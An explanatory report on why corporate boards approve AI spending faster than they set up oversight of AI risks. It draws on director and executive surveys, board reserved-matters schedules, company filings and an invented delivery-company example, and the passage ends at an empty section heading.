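# Why boards approve AI spending faster than they build oversight of it

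## What boards decide and what they oversee

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise its executives. The board hires and, if necessary, fires the chief executive, approves the company's largest decisions and oversees its risks. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, boards have approved a great deal of spending on artificial intelligence (AI). Surveys suggest that they have been slower to set up oversight of its risks, such as a chatbot that misleads customers, a hiring tool that breaks discrimination law or, at the few companies that build the most capable models, harm to people who never dealt with the company. The same ten or so directors approve spending and oversee risk, but these are different kinds of work.

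### How a board works

Most directors are outsiders who do the job part-time. The *2025 US Board Index* (2025), from the executive and director recruiting firm Spencer Stuart, covers the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The average board has 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 are independent, which means roughly that they have no job at the company and no other close tie to it. These boards met 7.1 times in the year on average, down from 8.1 in 2015, and nearly a third met five times or fewer. Across a wider set of American listed companies, Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found that most boards have eight to 12 directors and three to four committees. Mitie, a British company that cleans and maintains buildings, provides for six board meetings in a normal year in its *Schedule of matters reserved for the Board* (2026).

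Small committees of directors do much of the detailed work. Every S&P 500 board has one for audit, one for pay and one for nominating new directors. The audit committee oversees the company's accounts and internal controls, and meets about eight times a year, more often than the full board. Of the boards Spencer Stuart counted, only 11% have a separate risk committee, mostly at financial companies, and 18% have a science and technology committee. Science and technology committees are most common in healthcare, where 45% of boards have one, compared with 20% in information technology, so the overall figure is a poor guide to AI oversight. A board remains responsible for the work it delegates to committees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes committees in its 2023 principles of corporate governance as monitoring and advisory bodies, and holds the whole board answerable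 for decisions unless the law provides otherwise.

Directors depend on management for nearly everything they know about the company, because executives write the papers, choose the figures and give the presentations. The OECD expects directors to act "on a fully informed basis", but acknowledges that those from outside the company typically have less access to information than its managers. Its remedies are direct contact with people such as the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit (the staff who check the company's own controls), and outside advice at the company's expense. These help directors who already have a question, but are less useful with a new technology, where directors may not know what to ask.

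### How AI money comes before the board

British listed companies often publish a list of the decisions that only the board may take, and these lists show how spending gets its approval. In PZ Cussons' *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026), from a maker of soap and other household goods, the executives draw up the annual budget, the board approves it, and the executives carry it out. Moonpig's *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026) has more detail. The board of Moonpig, which sells greeting cards online, approves:

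- the annual budget, including capital expenditure;
- any material spending outside the budget, beyond tolerances fixed in advance;
- investments and capital projects above £12 million;
- contracts worth more than £12 million, and series of related commitments that add up to more than that;
- acquisitions that are large relative to the company.

Below those lines, executives spend on their own authority, up to limits the board sets. Videndum's *Matters reserved to the Board* (2025) follows the same pattern for capital spending and ordinary contracts, with the limits in a separate schedule.

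AI spending can take any of these routes. A data centre is a capital project, a long agreement for computing power is a supply contract, and buying an AI start-up, or a stake in one, is an acquisition or an investment. A big enough deal gets its own vote. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, for example, gives February 20, 2026 as the date on which the Japanese investment group's board resolved to put more money into OpenAI. But much AI spending never gets a separate board vote. A department takes out a subscription for a few hundred thousand pounds, or a supplier adds an AI feature to software the company already licenses, and the directors vote only on a yearly total that includes it. The AI part of that total is also hard to find. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors from the accounting and consulting firm, counts data preparation, computing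 capacity, outside partners and staff training as AI spending along with the tools themselves, and a company may well carry these under several budget headings.

Even a clearly labelled AI budget may be a poor guide to what the company will spend, because many suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber used up a year's AI money in the first few months of the year. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, consuming tokens as it goes. Commenting on that report, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025,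 before anyone could have predicted how popular these agents would become.

Boards approve AI spending in two rather different ways. Sometimes directors debate and vote on a named project. Often they approve a spending total in which AI is a small part that can grow or shrink.

Companies set spending limits, and under rules like Moonpig's, a large enough overrun would go back to the directors. These limits mostly sort decisions by price, which is a poor measure of risk. A £50,000 chatbot that talks to every customer may expose a company to more trouble than a £20 million server room. Moonpig's rules also include some triggers that do not depend on price, such as a move into a new type of activity or a change in contract terms for business-critical systems. They name nineteen policies that the board must adopt and maintain, from procurement to whistleblowing. None is about AI, though the board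 can still consider AI under its general duty to review risk and internal control.

### What working oversight consists of

A board oversees a risk by continually getting information about it, questioning management and acting on what it learns. PwC's guide gives concrete examples of most of what a board needs in place to do this for AI.

Someone in management has to be responsible for AI. PwC says this can be a chief AI officer or the chief operating officer, as long as one person is accountable. That person has to report regularly to the board or a committee, and the reports need to draw on a current inventory of the AI the company built, the AI inside software it bought, and the AI tools its employees use. No board can review every item, so management sorts the uses into tiers of risk. PwC's criteria include whether a system handles sensitive data, interacts with the public, or acts without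 a human's approval.

The reports also need measures. PwC suggests measures such as the share of high-risk systems that have passed testing and an independent assessment, the number of serious incidents escalated to senior leaders, and the share of those incidents that the company fixed on time. It warns against relying on counts of users or tokens, which show little beyond activity. Boards also need escalation thresholds, which are rules written in advance about which events go to the board at once. Without them, the board might not hear bad news until its next meeting, which may be seven weeks away at an average S&P 500 company.

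Finally, someone has to be able to challenge what management reports, such as a director who knows the field, an outside adviser, or an internal audit team that can test a model itself. This is probably the hardest part to provide, and the other parts are much less useful without it, because the board sees only what management chose to report.

PwC sells advice and assurance on these matters, so it has an interest in making the list long. Its guide offers no evidence that boards with all these parts have fewer failures. The case for them rests mostly on logic, because directors cannot question an owner if none has been named, or apply a threshold to something that nobody counts.

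Oversight takes more than a yearly check. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare each year whether the company's most important controls work. *Provision 29 the final stretch*, from the accounting firm EY, advises boards to be ready to show how ongoing monitoring and the year-end review together support that declaration.

### One vote, and the year after it

Corran Parcels, an invented delivery company, has ten directors, holds seven board meetings a year and requires a separate vote on any project above $10 million.

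In December 2025 the finance chief presents the 2026 budget. It includes $70 million for technology, of which $6 million is for AI: a route planner, a customer-service chatbot and some coding tools. One director asks about fuel prices, and another asks whether the chatbot will reduce staff. The board approves the budget that morning. Managers may start spending on January 1 and continue until December without further action from any director.

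In February a director asks who is responsible for the chatbot's mistakes and learns that responsibility is split among three executives. By the April meeting the chief executive has put the chief operating officer in charge, and she brings a first inventory. It lists 31 uses of AI, compared with three in the budget. Eleven came with software that Corran already licensed, and staff had adopted several others on their own. The board assigns the subject to its audit committee.

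In June the committee agrees on risk tiers and puts four systems in the top one, including a tool for screening job applicants that nobody had budgeted for. It asks how often the chatbot gives customers wrong information. Nobody has kept a record, so engineers spend the summer building one. After the first report with figures arrives in September, the committee requires that any error affecting more than 500 customers be reported to its chair within two days. It also finds that internal audit has no one who can test a model, and pays an outside firm to do it.

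In November the chatbot gives 1,200 customers the wrong customs rules. The chief operating officer calls the chair the next day. The committee asks why testing missed the fault and learns that the tests never covered parcels going abroad. It has management stop the chatbot from answering those questions until the chatbot passes a new test. In December the board checks that this has happened. At the same meeting it votes on the 2027 budget, which includes money for AI agents that can issue refunds without a human, so the tiers, the measures and the threshold all need to be reviewed again.

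Nobody at Corran was negligent. The directors settled the budget in a single vote, but oversight took most of a year to set up and needed work from people outside the boardroom. It can still lapse if the chief operating officer leaves or the committee stops reading the reports closely after a few quiet quarters.

### Four things that people confuse

Arguments about boards and AI often confuse four things. Corran's chatbot and route planner are the company's use of AI. The tests, the error log and the limits on what the chatbot may answer are management's controls on that use. Uber's monthly cap is also a management control. Caledonia Investments' *Governance framework* (2026) describes another, a working group in which members from different parts of the investment company help develop and carry out its AI policy. Corran's audit committee exercises board oversight when it questions the chief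 operating officer and has the chatbot restricted. If a Corran director pastes her board papers into a chatbot to get a summary, that is a director's own use of AI.

A company can have any of these without the others. Managers may run strict controls that the board never asks about. A board may make a committee responsible for AI when management has built no controls for it to oversee.

Confusing directors' own use of AI with their oversight of the company's AI matters most when someone quotes a statistic. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of corporate secretaries and company lawyers, found that half of the public companies that answered had no board-specific policy on AI. The question was about directors using AI for their own board work, so the result doesn't show that half of all boards neglect AI risk. A board with no such policy may oversee the company's AI very well. PwC's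 guide also blurs the distinction when it describes using AI in the boardroom as "becoming part of effective oversight". A director who prepares with a chatbot may ask better questions, but using the chatbot is not itself oversight.

### The oversight lag and how to measure it

The oversight lag is the time between when a company commits money to a technology and when its board has a working way to oversee that technology's risks. Both dates are harder to establish than they seem.

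At Corran, the obvious starting point for measuring the lag is the budget vote of December 2025. The end point could be April, when the audit committee took on the subject; September, when it first saw real figures; or November, when the company first acted on what the committee had learned. The lag is then four, nine or eleven months. September fits the definition best, because by the end of that meeting the committee had an owner, reports, measures and a threshold, with an outside tester to follow. But outsiders could observe April far more easily, because companies disclose their committees' responsibilities and keep their board papers private. The starting point could also be earlier. If one of those eleven embedded tools came with a software licence from 2024, Corran committed money to AI a year or more before its board voted on any spending labelled as AI.

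To show a lag across many companies, a researcher would need to know when each company's board approved AI spending and when its oversight was working, using the same test of "working" for all of them. The researcher would also have to keep following companies whose boards never built working oversight. A survey taken at one time cannot show the lag, because its result also depends on how many companies started spending recently. Suppose every board takes exactly nine months to build oversight after its company starts spending on AI. If 60% of the companies that spend on AI started within the past nine months, a survey would show 60% without oversight. If only 10% had started that recently when the survey was repeated some years later, it would show 10%, even though the lag was still nine months.

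The length of the lag would not show whether it does harm. Some delay is unavoidable when a board meets every seven weeks, so a researcher would need to compare AI with other new risks that boards have had to learn about. The researcher would also need a third date, when the system went into use. A board that approves a data centre two years before it opens has time to prepare, but Corran's chatbot was answering customers for months before any director could have learned how often it was wrong.

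## Surveys of directors and executives

A single survey cannot measure how long oversight lags behind spending, but it can show how many boards have approved AI spending without overseeing the risks if it asks the same people about both. Few surveys in 2025 and 2026 did so. Most asked about skills, policies or agendas, and the sponsor or a journalist then compared the answers with spending figures from elsewhere. One such figure comes from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, or BCG (2026), which surveyed 2,360 executives and reported that companies plan to double their AI spending in 2026. The figure does not show what those companies' boards do about risk.

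### Money and oversight at the same companies

For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior leaders of American businesses in February and March 2026. According to the firm's press release (Grant Thornton, 2026), three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 52% had set clear expectations for AI governance and 54% had made AI risk and opportunity part of ongoing oversight by the board or a committee.

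These totals don't show exactly how many boards approved a major AI investment without building AI risk into their oversight, but they do limit the possible range. If all of the 54% of boards with such oversight were among the 75% that approved an investment, then 21% of all boards approved one without it. At the other extreme, all of the 46% of boards without such oversight approved an investment. So among the boards that approved major AI investments, between 28% (21 out of 75) and 61% (46 out of 75) had not built AI risk into their oversight.

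Most respondents to Grant Thornton's survey were not well placed to know how their boards oversee AI. Of the 950, 390 worked in operations, 313 in finance and 234 in IT, and only 13 were chief executives or managing partners. A head of operations learns that the board has approved a big AI project when the money arrives, but may never hear that the audit committee now asks about AI every quarter. This would lower the oversight figures more than the spending figure, making the gap look larger than it is. Grant Thornton also took 100 respondents from each of nine industries and 50 from banking, so private equity funds count as much in the totals as all of manufacturing.

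Grant Thornton's report says that 48% of boards have not set expectations and 46% have not built AI risk into their oversight. It then wrongly states that "fewer than half" of boards have done each of these things, when slightly more than half have. A follow-up article, Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* (2026), counts a board as providing strong oversight only if it has set expectations, built AI into its ongoing oversight and attended briefings or classes on AI. Only 11% met this stricter test. The share of boards that oversee AI is therefore 54% or 11%, depending on the test, although both figures come from the same 950 answers.

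The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, also asked about both spending and oversight, and its results suggest the opposite. Its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) gave respondents a list of activities "relating to AI oversight" and asked which their board had performed. The *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) used the same list.

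| Activity | Public companies (146 answers) | Private companies (65 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 62% |
| Assessed the risks of AI | 49% | 43% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 25% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% | 18% |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% | 17% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% | 17% |
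| Set measures for management's reports | 6% | 15% |

Four times as many public company boards had adopted an AI governance framework as had approved an annual AI budget. This more likely reflects how AI spending reaches boards than a tendency to establish oversight first. Boards probably see most AI spending as part of a yearly total, as Corran's did, or as a single large project, which Grant Thornton's question would cover but NACD's might not. The list's heading probably mattered too, because directors thinking about oversight may not count a budget vote as an example of it.

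NACD's list is still the best available guide to what boards have put in place to oversee AI. Boards commonly discuss AI, but far fewer have inventories or measures. Of the 146 public company respondents, nine said their board had set measures for management to report.

### The 22% figure

Many accounts of the oversight lag rely on a smaller poll. In August 2025 Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards, and the magazine *Corporate Board Member* asked directors of American public companies whether their board had "formally discussed or adopted any policies" on AI governance, ethics or risk oversight. Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) gives four answers:

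- 22% had adopted formal policies;
- 31% had discussed the subject but had no formal policy;
- 29% had not discussed it but had it on a coming agenda;
- 19% had not discussed it and had no plans to.

Nearly half of these boards had not formally discussed AI policy by the summer of 2025. That is more worrying than the 22%, because having a policy is a poor test of oversight. A board that adopted a policy in 2024 and never returned to it would be counted in the 22%, while a board that never adopted one but whose audit committee receives good reports on AI every quarter would be counted in the 31%.

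The sponsors infer "a large gap" between the use of AI and the policies that govern it. They compare the 22% with the 80% of directors who said in an earlier survey that their organisations were taking "some sort of action" on AI. The two figures come from different polls, and the action could include writing a policy.

A few months later, Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) described the 22% as the share of directors with AI governance processes to guide their own use of AI for board work, though the original question was much broader. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) kept the original meaning and added that another 60% of boards had discussed the matter or planned to.

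The number is also less exact than it looks. The sponsors describe the poll as a "focus-group style survey of a select group" of directors, and published it without a sample size. Their annual survey that autumn had about 200 respondents, so 200 is a reasonable guess at the most that this one could have had. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 22% and 200 directors, this is

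1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 16% and 28%. With 100 directors the margin would be about eight points. Either way most boards would have lacked a formal policy, so the broad finding survives. But the formula allows only for luck in drawing a random sample, and nobody drew this one at random.

### Skills, agendas and capital plans

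*What Directors Think 2026* reports an annual survey by Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute, which questioned 200 directors in September and October 2025. Asked to choose up to two areas where their company planned to focus its capital investments in 2026, 42% picked "technology adoption/integration", ahead of acquisitions and market expansion at 37% each. This option did not mention AI and could also cover other technology, such as a new accounting system, but the sponsors' summary treats it as AI spending. In a separate question that did name AI, 38% of directors listed deploying it across the business among their company's top three priorities.

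Only 8% of the same directors reported strong AI expertise on their board, 40% put technology, including AI, among the hardest subjects to oversee, and 27% said their board's crisis planning included AI-related risks. The survey comes closer to covering both spending and oversight at the same boards. But the sponsors published only totals for each question, which don't show whether the directors planning to spend are the ones whose boards lack a crisis plan for AI.

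PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) is the largest recent survey made up only of public company directors. About 600 directors, all from American companies, chose up to three skills that their board as a whole needs to strengthen "to provide more effective oversight", and 71% chose AI. This shows where directors want to improve. It doesn't show that 71% of boards are failing to oversee AI, because a board with a competent committee and good reports might still want to know more about a technology that changes every few months.

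PwC also asked directors what they look for in their next board member. Fit with the board's culture and ways of working was very important to 81%, and specialised expertise, such as cybersecurity, AI or sustainability, was very important to 27%. Directors say they lack knowledge of AI but recruit mainly for other qualities. This may be reasonable, because an AI specialist takes one of ten or so seats for years and also has to vote on pay, acquisitions and the choice of chief executive, while a board can bring in an adviser for an afternoon. But judging by the 27%, few boards plan to close the knowledge gap by recruiting.

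Some directors see AI spending itself as a risk. When PwC asked directors to name up to three AI risks that worried them, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, and 44% chose heavy investment without clear returns. Questioning management about returns is a form of AI oversight, but it may not reveal a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that misleads customers.

The consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, a board recruitment service, surveyed 772 board members and senior executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) gives the main result in its title, although the sample included executives as well as directors. Few risks come up at every meeting of a full board, so 26% may not be as low as the title suggests. If an audit committee hears about AI every quarter and reports to the board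 twice a year, its company falls into the other 74%. Protiviti also found that companies with high returns on AI discuss it more often, which may just mean that boards like to hear about things that are going well.

Some director surveys record little more than general worry. An independent research company surveyed more than 200 public company directors for the accounting firm BDO (2025) in August and September 2025. BDO's preview of the findings lists cybersecurity, data protection and rapid technological change among their concerns. Directors can have these concerns whether or not their boards have acted on them.

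### What executives and company lawyers see

Directors who answer surveys about AI oversight are assessing their own work. Company lawyers have less reason to flatter the board, and they often see AI systems before the board does because they review the contracts. In late 2026, Diligent Institute and the law firm Wilson Sonsini surveyed about 200 general counsel (companies' most senior lawyers) and other legal executives. As Sugue reported in *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (2026), nearly 60% said that AI adoption was moving faster than governance in their organisation. Respondents rated their boards' readiness to oversee AI risk at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Some 14% had no formal approach to governance and 27% were still working on policies and guidelines, so 41% had yet to reach a basic governance framework.

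Adding these percentages together would be wrong, since many lawyers presumably gave both answers. "Governance" here covers the whole organisation, including controls that managers run without the board. EY (2026) reported much the same opinion from senior AI executives, who said that processes and controls had fallen behind the deployment of AI.

Sugue reports that only 23% of the lawyers said their teams regularly brief the board or senior leadership on AI risks. Other departments, such as IT and security, handle the subject more often, so boards may be hearing about it from someone else, possibly the people who installed the systems. Only 28% of the lawyers worked for public companies, which makes these results hard to compare with PwC's or Diligent's polls of public company directors.

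In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026), about 60% of the chief executives surveyed agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation." BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026, at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, 76% of them private. Directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think that their company was moving too slowly.

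If the chief executives are right, some boards may be pushing for AI themselves, and the directors who know least may push hardest. The usual account of the lag, in which boards readily approve AI projects that eager managers bring them, would then be incomplete. But the chief executives may be overstating the pressure, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and a chief executive whose AI projects are behind schedule has a motive to call the board impatient. Directors themselves seem less impatient. In a 2026 poll of 104 public company directors, described in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 27% said that their company was adopting AI too slowly.

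### Committees and delays

Two large surveys seem to contradict the idea that oversight lags behind spending. Sedgwick, which handles insurance claims and related risks for other businesses, surveyed 300 senior people at Fortune 500 companies. Seventy percent said their company had an AI risk committee, according to *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags* (Estrada, 2025).

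Risk & Insurance's *Companies Build AI Oversight but Struggle With Operational Readiness* (2025) describes the committees in Sedgwick's survey as "cross-functional", which means they are groups of managers from different departments. Board committees are much rarer. Only 11% of S&P 500 boards have a separate risk committee of any kind, by Spencer Stuart's count, and only 6% of NACD's public company respondents had a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI. Sedgwick's respondents were also managers. They ranged from chief executives down to vice presidents and "directors", a title that here refers to middle-to-senior employees rather than board members.

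The 70% is still good news for boards, because a committee of managers can do much of the groundwork for their oversight. In the same survey, 41% had a dedicated AI governance team, and 14% said their company was fully prepared to deploy AI. Risk & Insurance calls the difference between 70% and 14% a 56-point gap between committees and readiness. The gap is hard to interpret, because some companies may add to it by holding back from deploying AI after their committees found problems.

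IBM's survey is harder to reconcile with the view that oversight lags behind spending, because the answers suggest that many companies have at least some controls. Between April and June 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,667 executives in charge of AI strategy, governance or implementation in 33 countries and territories. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. 73% said that their organisation had identified the decisions that need human oversight, and 61% that it had clearly set out who may decide what about AI and applied those rules consistently.

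The 75% figure does not show whether the delays did any good, because it includes both useful safety tests and month-long waits for someone to process a form. It also does not show whether boards had any part in the delays, and executives whose job is to get AI working probably notice delays more than other people do. Still, the result counts against the claim that nothing holds up AI spending.

It also has to fit with another IBM survey, conducted early in the year, in which 70% of 2,000 technology executives said that teams in their organisation were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track (CIO Dive, 2026). Both can easily be true. A large official project has to wait for legal review, a security check and perhaps a committee. Meanwhile employees sign up for tools on their own, as they did at Corran, and face no delay because nobody responsible for review knows about it.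 If this is what is happening, companies control the expensive projects fairly well and miss many of the cheap ones, some of which may carry more risk.

### Whether the gap is closing

Deloitte's *Governance of AI* asked similar people the same questions in its first and second editions, so its results can show change over time. The share of respondents who said that AI was not on the board's agenda fell from 45% to 31%, and the share who said that their board had little or no knowledge or experience of AI fell from 79% to 66%.

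Executives have moved faster. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that about three-quarters of companies had a chief AI officer in 2026, compared with 26% in 2025 (Hale, 2026, *'2026 is the year CEOs must rewire the C-suite'*). Only 18% of the AI executives in IBM's other survey had full control over AI investment decisions, so the title doesn't guarantee authority. But a board that asks who is responsible for AI is now much more likely to get an answer.

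PwC's surveys show a trend in the opposite direction. In both 2025 and 2026, 55% of directors thought at least one colleague should be replaced. The share of those directors who cited a lack of expertise as a reason rose from 21% to 39%, far too large a change to be due to chance. PwC did not ask which expertise was missing. Directors' standards may have risen with their own knowledge. If so, boards could be improving even as they become less satisfied.

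Other apparent trends come from changes in the survey questions. NACD reported a large rise in attention to AI at private companies, from 23% of boards in 2023 to 62% in 2025. According to NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), however, the 2023 figure is for boards that discussed AI regularly, and the 2025 figure is for boards that had set aside agenda time for it. A board that had scheduled only one discussion of AI would therefore count in the 2025 figure but not in the 2023 one. For public companies, NACD (2025) called AI a routine topic on more than 60% of boards, again based on the agenda question. The 2026 edition cannot extend the series, because NACD (2026) dropped the separate section on AI and organised the report around strategy, risk and human capital.

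Polls by Diligent and *Corporate Board Member* are also hard to compare across years. Their 2026 poll found that 6% of directors had a formal AI policy specific to the board, but this doesn't show a drop from the earlier 22%, because the 2026 question was about rules for directors' own use of chatbots and similar tools. Small samples also make comparisons difficult. Board Practices Quarterly's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025) returned to a question about company AI policies from 2023, when 13% of companies had one. Only 54 people answered the second time, which gives a margin of error of up to 13 points.

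The most misleading comparison appeared in October 2026, in *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, 2026). It uses a survey by the Business Transformation World Summit, a conference organiser, of 185 people who lead transformation programmes at their organisations. Bacudo reports that the share of organisations increasing their investment in AI-driven transformation rose by 46% over the year, while adoption of AI governance policies rose by 7%, to 46% of organisations. Bacudo describes this as a widening gap.

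The two growth rates measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless. A company can increase its AI spending every year, but it adopts its first AI policy only once. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies increased their spending last year and 73 did so this year, a rise of 46%. If all 100 already had a policy, adoption grew by 0%, and the gap is 46 points even though no company lacks a policy. If instead the number with a policy rose from two to four, adoption grew by 100%, more than twice as fast as the investment measure, so the gap disappears even though 96 companies still have no policy.

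It is also unclear whether the 7% is relative growth, from 43% of organisations to 46%, or a rise of seven percentage points, from 39%. The distinction hardly matters with 185 respondents, because if the previous year's sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a ten-point difference between the two years. The useful findings are that 46% of these organisations had an AI governance policy in the summer of 2026, and 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one.

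### Who pays for the surveys and who answers them

Nearly every sponsor sells something to companies that feel behind on AI. PwC, EY, BDO, Deloitte, Grant Thornton, Protiviti and BCG sell advice, and several also sell audits of controls. Diligent sells governance software, and its pulse check ends with an advertisement for two AI governance products. Grant Thornton's article on strong boards includes a button for requesting a meeting. Wilson Sonsini advises companies on the legal risks its survey describes, NACD offers courses and a certificate for directors, and BoardProspects helps boards find new members. IBM sells both AI and tools for governing it. Navrina Singh, the outside expert in Estrada's article on Sedgwick, runs Credo AI, which makes an AI governance platform.

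This is no reason to think that anyone made up the numbers. Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline. Protiviti reported that "only 26%" of boards discuss AI at every meeting, but it could have asked how many had discussed it in the past year and led with a much higher figure. The reporting errors do not all favour the sponsor. Grant Thornton's "fewer than half" makes boards look worse than its data do, but Diligent's summary of its pulse check makes them look better. It says that "nearly a third" of boards had yet to address AI policy in a meeting, when the two answers that mean this add up to 48%.

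Who answers a survey probably affects the results more than who sponsors it. NACD surveys its own members, who have joined an organisation that aims to make them better directors, and those who answer questions about AI oversight are likely to be more interested in it than those who don't. Both effects should make boards look better than they are. Surveys of executives may make boards look worse than they are, since most executives see little of what a board does. The two groups' answers roughly agree, which is some reassurance. In 2025, about half of NACD's public company respondents said that their board had assessed the risks of AI, and in 2026 about half of the executives Grant Thornton surveyed said that their board had built AI risk into its regular oversight.

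These surveys rely on what respondents chose to report, and agreement among respondents is weak evidence because they might all be mistaken. Grant Thornton warns that its results represent "perceptions and experiences" and that "audit" in its questions did not refer to an actual audit. An executive who says the board has made AI part of its oversight may mean that a committee reviews incidents every quarter, or only that one presentation included a slide on AI.

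## What company filings show

Listed companies describe their risks and their boards in annual filings. Each filing has a company's name and a date, so researchers can follow the same companies over time, which anonymous surveys rarely allow. Investors can also sue a company that misleads them in a filing. But American rules don't yet require companies to say which directors oversee AI, so filings show only what companies chose to disclose about that oversight.

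### How researchers count

Researchers count AI disclosures using three kinds of document. Form 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a risk factors section that describes what could hurt the business. The proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, profiles the directors and explains how the board oversees risk. Committee charters set out each committee's duties. For each company, researchers find and read the passages that mention AI, then record a yes or no.

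The result depends heavily on what earns a yes. Rizak and Lomax (2025), in *AI in Focus in 2025*, examined the 2024 proxy statements of S&P 500 companies for ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance. They counted a company as overseeing AI if it met any of these conditions:

- the board or a committee was responsible for AI, or the company merely listed AI among the topics they had considered that year;
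- at least one director had AI expertise;
- the company had an AI ethics board, which could be a group of employees.

By this test, 31% of companies had oversight. Just under 14% disclosed explicit oversight by the board or a committee, though the same paper gives this figure as 11% elsewhere.

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* used a similarly loose test. It found that, as of 2024, 39% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed AI oversight through a committee, an expert director or an ethics board. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) repeated the figure in the present tense in April, when it was badly out of date. Niemann's *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (2025) found that about 40% of Fortune 100 companies had assigned AI to a board committee by mid-2025, up from 11% a year earlier.

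### Naming the risk and naming the overseer

The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to a press release from The Conference Board, an American business research group. The group's original report, *From Principles to Practice* (Andrew Jones, April 2026), combines data from filings with a survey of 130 specialists in governance and related fields.

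Some of the 83% may have written only a sentence or two. Niemann found that 36% of Fortune 100 companies listed AI as a separate risk factor in 2025, up from 14%. Lawyers also have good reason to add a warning whether or not the board has discussed AI, because a company is harder to sue over chatbot errors if it has warned investors about them. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) describes risk-factor drafting as "inherently defensive".

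ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* reports that 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed in 2025 that the board or a committee oversaw AI risk. Since 83% told investors that AI was a risk, at least 61% did so without disclosing such oversight.

These figures also allow a very rough estimate of the lag. Only 3.2% of S&P 500 companies explicitly identified AI as a matter for board oversight in 2023, according to JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The share was between 11% and 14% in 2024. Disclosure of oversight therefore reached 12% about a year after disclosure of risk did. But this estimate measures the lag from when a company warned about AI, which may be long after it began spending, and the companies that first disclosed the risk may not have been the first to disclose oversight.

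Most of the newest counts come from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which is related to ISS-Corporate, and Glass Lewis. Both are proxy advisers, firms that advise investment funds on how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 American companies disclosed board oversight of AI. From Glass Lewis, *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) covers the S&P 100, and *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) covers Europe.

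| Companies | Date of data | Disclose board oversight of AI | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large European companies | 2026 | about 70% | Castro and colleagues |
| S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% | Wenger |
| Fortune 100 | 2025 | 40% (committees only) | Niemann |
| S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% | ISS-Corporate |
| S&P 500 and Russell 3000 | January 2026 | 8% | ISS |

Company size seems to explain much of the variation in whether companies disclose AI oversight. If 54 of the roughly 110 S&P 500 companies that disclose it are in the S&P 100, then about 56 of the other 400, or 14%, also disclose it. The same subtraction gives about 135 of 2,550 companies outside the S&P 500, or 5%. These figures are rough because each research team used its own criteria for what counts as disclosure.

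Smaller companies may oversee AI less, or they may write shorter proxy statements. The NACD survey suggests that at least some of the difference reflects how much companies disclose. Its 27% figure for AI oversight in committee charters is over three times the 8% that ISS found, although NACD's members are probably keener than most directors.

ISS also describes oversight as concentrated in industrials, information technology, consumer discretionary, financials and health care, which together account for nearly 75% of the companies that disclose it. But these five sectors also contain most American listed companies, so the 75% may not show any concentration.

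Disclosure can change quickly. Castro and colleagues found that more than half of large companies in continental Europe had an AI policy in 2026, up from about one in five in 2025. In the Russell 1000, roughly the thousand largest American listed companies, the share rose from about 15% to 21%.

### Directors with AI expertise

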